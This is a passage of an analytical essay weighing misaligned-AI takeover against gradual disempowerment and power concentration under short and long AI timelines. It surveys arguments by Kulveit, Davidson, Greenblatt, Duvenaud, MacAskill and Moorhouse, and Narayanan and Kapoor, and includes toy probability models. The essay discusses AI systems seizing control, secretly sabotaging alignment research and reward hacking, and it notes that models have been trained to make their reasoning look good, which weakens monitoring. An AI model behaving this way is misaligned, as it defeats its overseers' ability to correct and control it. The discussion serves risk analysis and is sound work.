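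Short timelines therefore worsen a danger that incentives create. A country with thirty years to prepare could pass better laws, but its companies and ministries would be under pressure throughout to replace people with AI. The extra time helps only if people use it to change the incentives, for instance by spreading ownership of AI widely before workers lose their bargaining power.

Slow change may also raise less alarm. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Voters in the early stages would see higher pay and probably better public services. Many individual choices to hand decisions to AI would also make sense. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, points to a large body of research since 1954 in which statistical predictions beat human judgement in some fields. People who refuse to use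 AI in those fields will make worse decisions, but handing over enough decisions could leave nobody in charge.

A bleaker argument is that a smooth takeoff would still end badly within decades, even if the first very capable AI systems were fairly benign and defences against rogue ones worked. Digital minds can copy themselves, and some will put more of their resources into expanding than others, so their copies will make up a growing share of all AI. Because digital minds think and copy themselves quickly, many generations can fit into a few decades. When unclaimed energy and materials run out, they will start competing for what humans use.

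Kulveit and colleagues quote an estimate along these lines from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put a further 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

Critch's figures are a personal judgement. The argument about expansion also assumes that AI is only partly aligned and that no authority is strong enough to enforce limits. If people and benign AI systems agreed on limits while they still held most of the resources, the expanding lines would have little room to grow. The argument is a good reason to act early in a slow takeoff, but it doesn't show that one is hopeless.

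### Who owns the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research group Forethought, objects that if workers lose their wages, the income will go to the machines' owners. By default these are human shareholders, and AI can invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could make copies so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to roughly the cost of running the systems. That would leave the systems nothing to save, and governments could tax any savings they did have.

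Davidson agrees that this leads to concentrated power, because most people own little capital, but he doesn't see why the owners would lose power too. He thinks a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies, each with truthful and extremely capable advisers, should notice that they are losing control and make a deal to stop it. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge.

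In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that owning capital is less secure than it looks. Holding the right assets is hard while technology is transforming the economy. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Another participant added that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, and that everyone would be in the pensioner's position if everyone lived off capital.

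Kulveit also doubted that formal owners would keep real control. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. AI that serves an institution could likewise leave its nominal head with little to do except sign off on decisions.

Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed after struggles with their parliaments, and James II was overthrown. The power also went to other people, so although the British case shows that a title can outlive the power behind it, it isn't an example of everyone losing power at once.

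A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave a different reason why leaders might fail to protect themselves. They could knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Anyone who refused might lose out to rivals who accepted. Davidson answered that this assumes misaligned AI, because otherwise the leaders could hand power to systems that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed, but said his main worry was that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI. Developers could then choose not to align their systems, even if they knew how, for fear of falling behind.

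Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand power to AI that wasn't aligned well enough. Part of the remaining dispute is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit called AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agreed that disempowerment wouldn't follow if "aligned" meant carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity.

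The capital objection depends on how fast AI wealth grows relative to human wealth. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth, and AI systems that answer to nobody control the other 1%. If human wealth grows by 20% a year after spending and AI wealth by 30%, the two are equal after about 57 years. If both grow at the same rate, people keep their 99% indefinitely. So someone who expects all humans to lose economic power has to explain why AI wealth would grow faster. Participants in the discussion pressed this point, arguing that people with AI advisers should be able to make the same investments. Human spending and the cost of using safer AI could explain some of the difference, but nobody in the discussion showed that the gap would be large or lasting.

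The objection seriously weakens the claim that every human loses power, at least if AI is well aligned. But it gives little reason to think that people who own no capital would keep theirs. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also warns that displacing workers could leave the vast majority with much less economic and political power. That risk is enough to support the premise that aligning each AI system doesn't prevent structural failure, because a system can do what its owner wants while everyone else loses influence.

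### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the gradual scenarios have another gap, which is that every feedback in them makes the problem worse. People lose their jobs and their say in government, and hardly anyone fights back. In reality, English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s.

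Jedlička expects similar conflict over AI. "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, could face "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of it. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of worker protection, may cope with the disruption better than the United States, and China's government may control the technology more tightly.

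Jedlička's criticism goes a little too far. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance, and they think people can still change course. They expect such measures to be costly, which would lead firms to get around them and cause countries that adopt them to fall behind. But they say much less about strikes, mass movements and revolts, and largely assume that AI-run security forces could contain an uprising. Jedlička is right that their account leaves out much of how societies have responded to new technology.

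Resistance has not always worked, though. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. When American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly to win limits on the use of AI, the studios still needed people to write scripts. A union whose members AI had already replaced would have much less to bargain with. A slow transition would give workers more years in which they could strike effectively, but they might see less reason to do so while wages were rising.

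Jedlička also thinks that society could react before the technology arrives. The "technological singularity" is the hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect that point to arrive, and that is powerful enough to redirect AI development. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that the bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A forecast of explosive AI progress could instead prevent what it predicts, if it frightened enough people into stopping the work.

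Alarming forecasts of short timelines could therefore help produce the resistance that is missing from the gradual scenarios. Jedlička doesn't assume that the resistance would win, and says a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about automated police and armies, a revolt that late would have little chance of success.

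## The case that short timelines put AI takeover first

Slow decline takes years, and so does the resistance that might stop it. If misaligned AI seizes control from everyone within months of becoming capable enough, neither has time to matter much. On this view, short timelines are a reason to work on alignment and to give structural risks less attention rather than more.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes two successive phases in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). In "Phase 1", people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, and if they fail, they lose. If they succeed, they reach "Phase 2", where they have to stop competition from pushing them to hand everything over to AI. Mowshowitz takes Phase 2 seriously. He thinks people would probably lose it too, and he knows of no good solution. But a reader who accepts his order could reasonably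 ask why anyone should work on Phase 2 while Phase 1 is going badly.

### Why takeover might come first

A short timeline puts takeover first only if a fast takeoff follows. Greenblatt, now Redwood Research's chief scientist, argued for a fast takeoff in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). He expects AI to do all AI research by around 2030 or 2031, and thinks this would produce four or five years' worth of AI progress in a single year. Five years' worth is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and Anthropic's Mythos 5. By the end of that year or so, he would expect AI to be better than people at every job, including politics.

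His main reason is that computers can check much of AI research. A company can ask a model to train a small model faster, measure the result, and reward whatever worked. Partial success is also visible, whereas a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished.

Dwarkesh Patel, the host, objected that researchers were already trying to build reasoning models in 2022 and succeeded only when they had far more computing power. To get from GPT-3 to Mythos on GPT-3's computing budget, AI researchers would need methods good enough to make up for a roughly thousandfold difference. Greenblatt agreed that computing power helps a lot, partly because it compensates for sloppy experiments, but he thought a huge number of skilled researchers would help too. Patel had long been sceptical but came away thinking the speedup was plausible.

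Such a year would be dangerous because safety researchers need time to study each system. By the time they understood how one model behaved, the company might be using a much more capable one. Gradual disempowerment would hardly have begun, because a government that needs its taxpayers and soldiers at the start of the year will probably still need most of them at the end.

*Gradual Disempowerment* largely describes what would happen during a long period of technological unemployment. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, has said that faster change would be a good objection to its scenario.

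Davidson puts structural problems second for a different reason. By the time people can see a takeover coming, it may be too late to stop, and the AI systems or people behind it will be fighting back. A gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand what is happening, and they can use powerful AI to respond. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work on structural problems until later.

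He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned long enough to cause a slow decline. Companies would set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. Davidson allows that AI might stay somewhere in between, perhaps because people chose not to make it truthful, and he thinks the gradual scenario is most useful for thinking about that case.

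These arguments are strongest under different conditions. Takeover comes first if AI improves very fast, but people can deal with structural problems as they appear only if those problems develop slowly. If AI makes five years of progress in one year, layoffs and the automation of government could also come suddenly. People who avoided a takeover would then have little time to learn from watching these problems develop, and would rely mostly on help from aligned AI.

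### The same risk in a worse world

An invented example shows what the order of events does to the size of each risk. A structural failure can follow only if no takeover has happened, so its total probability is

P(structural failure) = P(no takeover) × P(structural failure if no takeover).

Suppose a shorter timeline raises the chance of takeover from 10% to 40%. It also gives institutions less time, so the chance that they fail if there is no takeover rises from 20% to 30%.

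| | Longer timeline | Shorter timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of structural failure if no takeover | 20% | 30% |
| Total chance of structural failure | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of one disaster or the other | 28% | 58% |
| Fall in that chance if takeover were impossible | 8 points | 28 points |
| Fall in that chance if structural failure were impossible | 18 points | 18 points |

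The shorter timeline makes institutions 50% more likely to fail, but the total chance of structural failure stays at 18% because fewer worlds survive takeover to face it. Shortening the timeline changes the bigger problem from structural failure to takeover.

In the example, takeover now ranks above structural risk, but structural risk still matters. An 18% chance of disaster is as bad as it was before, and someone who thought that chance justified a career spent reducing it can still think so.

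The result also depends on the numbers. In this model, preventing takeover does more good than preventing structural failure whenever the chance of takeover is higher than the chance of structural failure if there is no takeover. If the shorter timeline raised that second chance to 45% instead of 30%, the total structural risk would rise to 27%, and preventing structural failure would again do more good. Someone who thinks institutions are very fragile can therefore accept the order of events and still give priority to structural failure.

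### What can wait for aligned AI

If aligned AI could solve the structural problems, the 30% in the example would be much too high. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse take this possibility seriously and agree that some work can wait. AI may soon make today's manual searches for new drugs redundant, for example, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes what people want. But they give several kinds of exception.

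Some challenges arrive before AI that can deal with them. For instance, AI might distort public debate before anyone can use it to govern the systems responsible. More seriously, a group of people might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen earlier than an AI takeover, since seizing power is easier for AI with willing human helpers who already hold some power than for AI acting alone. More capable AI couldn't then restore the old balance of power, because the people who had seized the country would control it.

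This exception causes trouble for anyone who ranks problems by which comes first. If a human takeover is likely to come before an AI takeover, the same reasoning would put power concentration first. Davidson seems to accept this, since he treats AI-enabled coups as urgent for the same reasons as AI takeover and would postpone only the slower problems.

The chance to influence other, later challenges comes early. The norms that governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest an agreement that, at least for a while, nobody should send probes to settle other solar systems without wide approval. This would deliberately put off a decision until superintelligent AI could help with it.

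Time lags are another reason to start early. Negotiators can take years to agree a treaty, and even superintelligent AI might not speed them up much. People also need time to learn, so if humans remain in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they know and believe when AI starts to improve quickly. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their positions for years, and replacing them can take months or longer, so many of those in charge at the start of a one-year takeoff would still be there at the end.

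Finally, some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having them all, because the first fifth is worth far more to them than the last. They could agree in advance that whichever country reached superintelligence first would share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Afterwards, the winner would have no reason to offer such a deal. Similarly, within a country, almost all Americans might now support rules to stop a tiny group from taking over the government, but those who come to expect great power from AI will have a reason to oppose them.

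The deal between countries is the least convincing of these exceptions. The countries have to sign it before the race ends, but the loser needs it to hold afterwards, when the winner may be strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and hope AI could help.

The time lags are harder to dismiss, because even if AI designs a reform overnight, people still have to agree to it. But cultural changes could probably wait if aligned AI arrived soon and people were still free to change their minds.

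People can also influence how AI helps. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting data and building specialised tools now, so that AI becomes useful for particular problems sooner. During a very fast takeoff, even a few months' head start could be enormously valuable. Developers are also deciding how AI advisers will behave, including whether they will help a politician pursue narrow self-interest and whether they will push the politician to question a favourite theory. If only the leaders of a few companies can use the best advisers, everyone else will find it hard to hold those leaders to account.

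### Whether anyone would take the advice

Soon after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, Greenblatt objected that if each person or organisation has AI that is truly aligned with them, the AI will start working on the problem for them. Duvenaud called the objection obvious and admitted that the paper hadn't directly addressed it. Greenblatt expects people to ask their AI what a proposed way of running a company or government would lead to, and to choose something else if it predicts that humans will lose control. Shareholders, directors and officials don't need to be public-spirited to do this, because they want to keep their own power.

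Kulveit replied that this overstates how much control leaders have. Prime ministers and chief executives spend much of their time serving the needs of the institutions they head, and in return get status, money and some power. They may honestly believe that what is good for the institution is good for them. Kulveit also imagined a citizen whose AI confirms that the country is on a path to disempowerment and needs massive reform, but politely refuses to help because the government's overseers wouldn't allow it.

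People often ignore good advice today. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela. He either didn't ask or didn't listen, and it isn't obvious that an AI economist would have changed his mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly observe that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty or political views when they could listen to impartial experts.

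In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called aligned AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, but worried that people might see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate to prevent it. Before the First World War, many could see that war was likely, and some of their efforts to avoid it made things worse. He also expects governments to restrict what citizens' AI can do. A state that rightly stops AI from helping terrorists will also be tempted to stop it from organising a very effective protest, and to keep an unrestricted version for itself.

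Much of the disagreement is about whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once. Duvenaud imagines several small states in an arms race, each with superhuman AI diplomats. The diplomats might find a settlement that humans had missed. But they might also invent cleverer threats and ways to commit themselves to carrying them out, and states with weaker diplomats might reject a complicated deal for fear of being tricked. He says he doesn't know which would happen.

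Greenblatt's objection, like Davidson's about who owns the machines, is a reason to think it less likely that every human will lose power. But Greenblatt doesn't think this should reassure the typical person, and leaving structural problems to aligned AI is much safer for the people who will control the AI than for everyone else.

### What the tools have done so far

The best evidence that people listen to AI comes from experiments on persuasion. In one that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. A follow-up suggested the model succeeded mainly by giving relevant facts. This is encouraging, but the people in these experiments had much less to lose than a minister, who may lose allies or an election by changing position.

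Forecasting tools could give institutions earlier warning. At the start of 2025, expert human forecasters still outperformed the best language models. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to overtake them and earn trust by building a record of correct predictions. For negotiation, they hoped AI brokers would find deals that people currently miss, and that new monitoring methods would let countries check one another's compliance without exposing their secrets.

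Better forecasts may not speed up decisions much. In *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI, expects AI to become excellent at forecasting and to speed up technical safety research. But he thinks it won't, by default, help people reach agreement any faster. In his experience, officials have paid little attention to warnings even from forecasters with good records. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in hacking, the officials he met became more interested in cybersecurity, but their interest mostly didn't extend beyond it, and some asked whether it was just hype.

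He runs an organisation that tries to persuade such people, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly. But his account is also evidence against Davidson's hope that people will respond to gradual problems as they appear. If a sudden and well-publicised advance in hacking didn't get officials to consider the wider danger, a slow fall in workers' bargaining power may not either.

### Haste as a cause of takeover

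The 18% example treats takeover and structural failure as separate, but competition between companies and countries makes both more likely. Mowshowitz's two phases have the same weakness. A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* pointed out that Phase 2 pressures are already complicating Phase 1. For instance, some people at AI companies now feel a patriotic duty to help their country win.

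Greenblatt's own example, from his exchange with critics, shows how this can happen. He imagined two companies, either of which might be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. One doesn't care whether humans stay in control. The other pauses for a month to work on alignment, which gives it a 50% chance of solving the problem. Because of the pause, it finishes first only a third of the time, so it wins with aligned AI in one case out of six. If alignment were already solved, it wouldn't need to pause and would win half the time. Greenblatt wouldn't call the result gradual disempowerment, because the AI that takes over is misaligned, but the race is the reason a one-month pause reduces the company's chance of finishing first so much.

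A company could face a similar choice over a single model. Duvenaud, who has worked on tests for whether AI models can sabotage their developers, expects that a company may one day find it can use a model safely only with very expensive precautions, while its competitors are about to release a similar model without them. Better tests would help by showing which precautions are necessary, but the company would still be tempted to skip them.

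Alignment already seems to be a problem in 2026. The head of CeSIA notes that no company claims to have solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, and that little public information explains why today's leading models mostly seem to behave well. Some of their misbehaviour is serious. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Greenblatt both saw a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as reward hacking, in which a system pursues a high score by means its developers didn't want. They disagreed about whether the same tendency could lead much more capable systems to seize control together.

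Companies also leave known precautions unused. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, the rating group SaferAI has given no AI company a score above 35% for its safety practices. A company that adopted the best existing practice from each of its rivals would score 59%. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris used to think that preventing misalignment would require deep new insights. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the danger, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to adopt.

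Sometimes the failures are basic. Researchers look for bad intentions in the reasoning that models write out. This works only if developers don't train models to make their reasoning look good, and Anthropic has accidentally trained models that way more than once.

Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at about 45% if companies carry on roughly as they do now, with perhaps ten people in each trying to put safety measures in place. With a strong, well-enforced international agreement that also slows development, his estimate falls to about 19%. These are one forecaster's judgements, and he has revised them before. But if they are even roughly right, more than half of the takeover risk depends on what governments and companies do together.

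Suppose that, in the invented example, competitive haste accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points of takeover risk, and an agreement removes it. The chance of takeover falls to 25%, and the chance of either disaster falls from 58% to 47.5%. The total chance of structural failure rises from 18% to 22.5%, because the world is more likely to survive long enough to face it, so the agreement would look harmful if judged by structural risk alone.

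Slow decline could also come first and make a takeover easier. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment, perhaps until AI runs much of the military and citizens have lost touch with how the state works, and then something faster, such as a coup. By then, fewer soldiers could refuse an order and fewer officials would notice that something was wrong.

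Only some structural problems are part of the takeover problem. An agreement that lets companies take precautions without falling behind would directly reduce takeover risk, as would keeping people in the chain of command. Better unemployment insurance would reduce it only indirectly, if at all. Someone who expects a takeover within a few years has good reason to work on the first two, but would have to justify working on unemployment insurance by its benefits if no takeover happens.

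## The case that adoption is slow enough for society to adapt

The case for prioritizing the risk of AI takeover assumes that events inside AI companies can change the world within months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the technology improves quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, came out two weeks after *AI 2027* and became the best-known alternative to it.

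"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually and while people remained in control of them.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI comes into wide use into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, often along with changes to organisations, habits and laws. In a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan used programming as an example. Language models are the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves. Diffusion would mean that people routinely have software tailored to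 them.

Fast progress at one stage doesn't guarantee fast progress at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, while preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no answer key. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that are easiest to test are often the least like real professional work, so test scores make AI look closer to transforming a profession than it is.

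### Why the later stages take so long

Safety is one reason adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they are likely to commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to check before use. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

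Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through similar practice and correction, but developing them took more than two decades because developers couldn't let the cars practise freely on public roads.

Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An AI system can't learn from documents how a particular hospital actually handles a difficult discharge. It has to learn on the job, perhaps separately in each hospital, and hospitals may not want to share their patients' data with an AI company.

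Organisations may also have to rearrange their work before a new technology is much use to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electrification of factories. In 1880 a typical factory had a steam engine or water wheel that turned a shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Commercial power stations opened in 1882, but *AI’s three stage revolution*, by the blogger curious-abhinav, puts electricity's share of factory energy at only 25% in 1909. Manufacturers took until about 1930 to move from shafts and belts to a separate motor for each machine, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

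Factory owners had good reason to hesitate, because electricity at first brought them little gain in efficiency. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which required new buildings, new ways of hiring and training, and more freedom for workers to make decisions. Each industry had to work out the details by experiment. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly showed up in productivity statistics.

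AI has some advantages over electricity in how quickly it can be adopted. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people over the internet on the day of its release, whereas a factory owner needed wires and motors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from using it well, though they accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. AI might also help managers redesign their offices. Electrification is good evidence that reorganising work is slow when people have to plan it all themselves, but weaker evidence of how long it takes with help from very capable AI.

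### The premise they deny

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the argument from short timelines to structural risks. They agree that aligning AI models isn't enough to keep people safe, and that institutions adjust at human speed, which their own argument depends on. But they reject one unstated assumption in the case for structural risks, that if capable AI arrives soon, social upheaval will too.

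In the notation of the four clocks, an institution is ready in time if *S* + *A* < *T* + *D*. Cutting the forecast for *T*, the time until capable AI, from fifteen years to three makes little difference if diffusion, *D*, takes another thirty. A slow hospital or regulator also adds to both sides of the inequality, because it lengthens diffusion as well as adaptation.

Suppose AI that can diagnose patients arrives in three years and a regulator needs eight years to write rules for it. If hospitals can't use the AI until the rules exist, the rules will be ready in time no matter how slow the regulator is. AI companions don't need approval, so if they become popular within two years, the same regulator will be too late.

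Slow institutions protect people when they control whether anyone can use the technology. Otherwise they leave people exposed to its harms for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example of the second case. Competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble social media and others to resemble aviation, where accidents are obvious and regulators are strict. They also call slow regulation a problem even if diffusion never speeds up.

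Their argument leaves out military AI, which they think needs separate analysis because so much of it is secret. This is a large gap for anyone worried about power concentration. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an automated army is one of the main ways a small group could seize a country. A government might build one without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless take structural risks very seriously. They write that if AI is normal technology, then inequality, job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power and democratic decline matter far more than catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. These harms come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests, much as factory owners used technology during the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the harms would threaten humanity's existence, but they reach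 a similar conclusion about the importance of structural risks without assuming a short timeline.

### Resilience instead of emergency measures

If AI does most of its harm when people use it, people can defend themselves at that point. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Because a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They would also guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and tracking dangerous materials.

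The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be very hard to enforce, because the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is difficult to obtain. Nonproliferation also gives more power to the few companies that have powerful AI, and one leak can undo it.

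In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They don't rule out all such measures, but they want a stronger justification for measures that have more of these features.

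They also want policies that will help, or at least do no damage, if their view of AI is wrong. Many resilience measures pass this test, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Others, such as releasing powerful models openly, might not. Open release would help defenders and spread power more widely, but they admit it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend such measures cautiously for now and say governments should be ready to reverse course.

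The 2026 essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Slow adoption therefore doesn't protect against misuse, so all the protection has to come from resilience.

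Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan write that decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened the American government's ability to do this, and they call its record on resilience underwhelming. Resilience, their alternative to emergency measures, therefore depends on the same slow institutions that worry people with short timelines, in the one area where both sides agree that harm could come quickly.

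### Common ground and revisions

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Some readers had come to favor the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange, since they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They said that, by the same reasoning, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against their thesis. This makes their view hard to test by watching AI's abilities alone, and they have put more effort into measuring how people use AI.

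Two months later they and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both sides expected AI to match experts on most existing tests soon, possibly by 2027 or 2028. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

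They also agreed that AI would stop being normal once there was "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect diffusion to remain fairly gradual and people to move to other tasks as AI takes over some of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world, not just in a laboratory.

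Kapoor and Narayanan's position shifted somewhat in 2026. In May, they and three colleagues acknowledged growing evidence that AI agents could do certain kinds of work almost alone for very long periods. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, and he thought nothing a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

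In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a new research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and study what slows AI's effects on society. The original essay had said little about self-improvement, and the 2025 guide had described the field as nowhere near it. They still expect organisations to set the pace of change, but they now write that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change" and that existing institutions need serious reform. On this view, slow adoption gives society time to adapt, but people still have to use that time to reform institutions.

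### Many users, little reorganisation

Adoption looks faster when measured by the number of users than by hours of use. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% three years after their first mass-market release. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The estimated gain in labour productivity was less than one percentage point.

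Narayanan and Kapoor summarise this as "deployment is not diffusion". They note that the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to only about 12% in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day.

The last figure supports them less than it first appears to. Use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use one. A company had changed a default setting, so hardly anybody had to learn a new skill or reorganise an office. Some barriers to adoption come from poor product design, and a company can remove those in a day.

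These surveys are also old by the standards of AI and mostly cover chatbots, whereas agents can now carry out large projects. The economy in 2026 still looks fairly normal. When Thompson wrote in May, American unemployment was below 5%, growth was average, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November the technology scholar Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

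This is good evidence that AI had not transformed most work by 2026, but weaker evidence about the next ten years, because economic statistics would look much the same early in a slow transition as shortly before a fast one.

### Faster research inside the companies

The reasons for slow adoption in hospitals and law firms apply much less to AI research. An AI company can use its own inventions without waiting for anyone else. The people who build a model work beside the people who use it and already know how their research is organised, and no regulator has to approve an experiment on a small model. If AI speeds up that research enough, a few companies could develop far more capable systems while most offices are still learning to use the old ones.

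There are signs that this has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and warns that self-improving AI could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they worked themselves.

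More code or more agent time doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, so figures on completed tasks are more useful. OpenAI said in November that its agents were completing 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference (running a finished model) (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). OpenAI said that humans were still central to AI development.

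Completing 46% of these tasks is much less than doing 46% of the research, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and many projects take months. On the generous assumption that agents did a share *p* of all research work instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

| Share of research done by agents | Speed of research |
|---|---|
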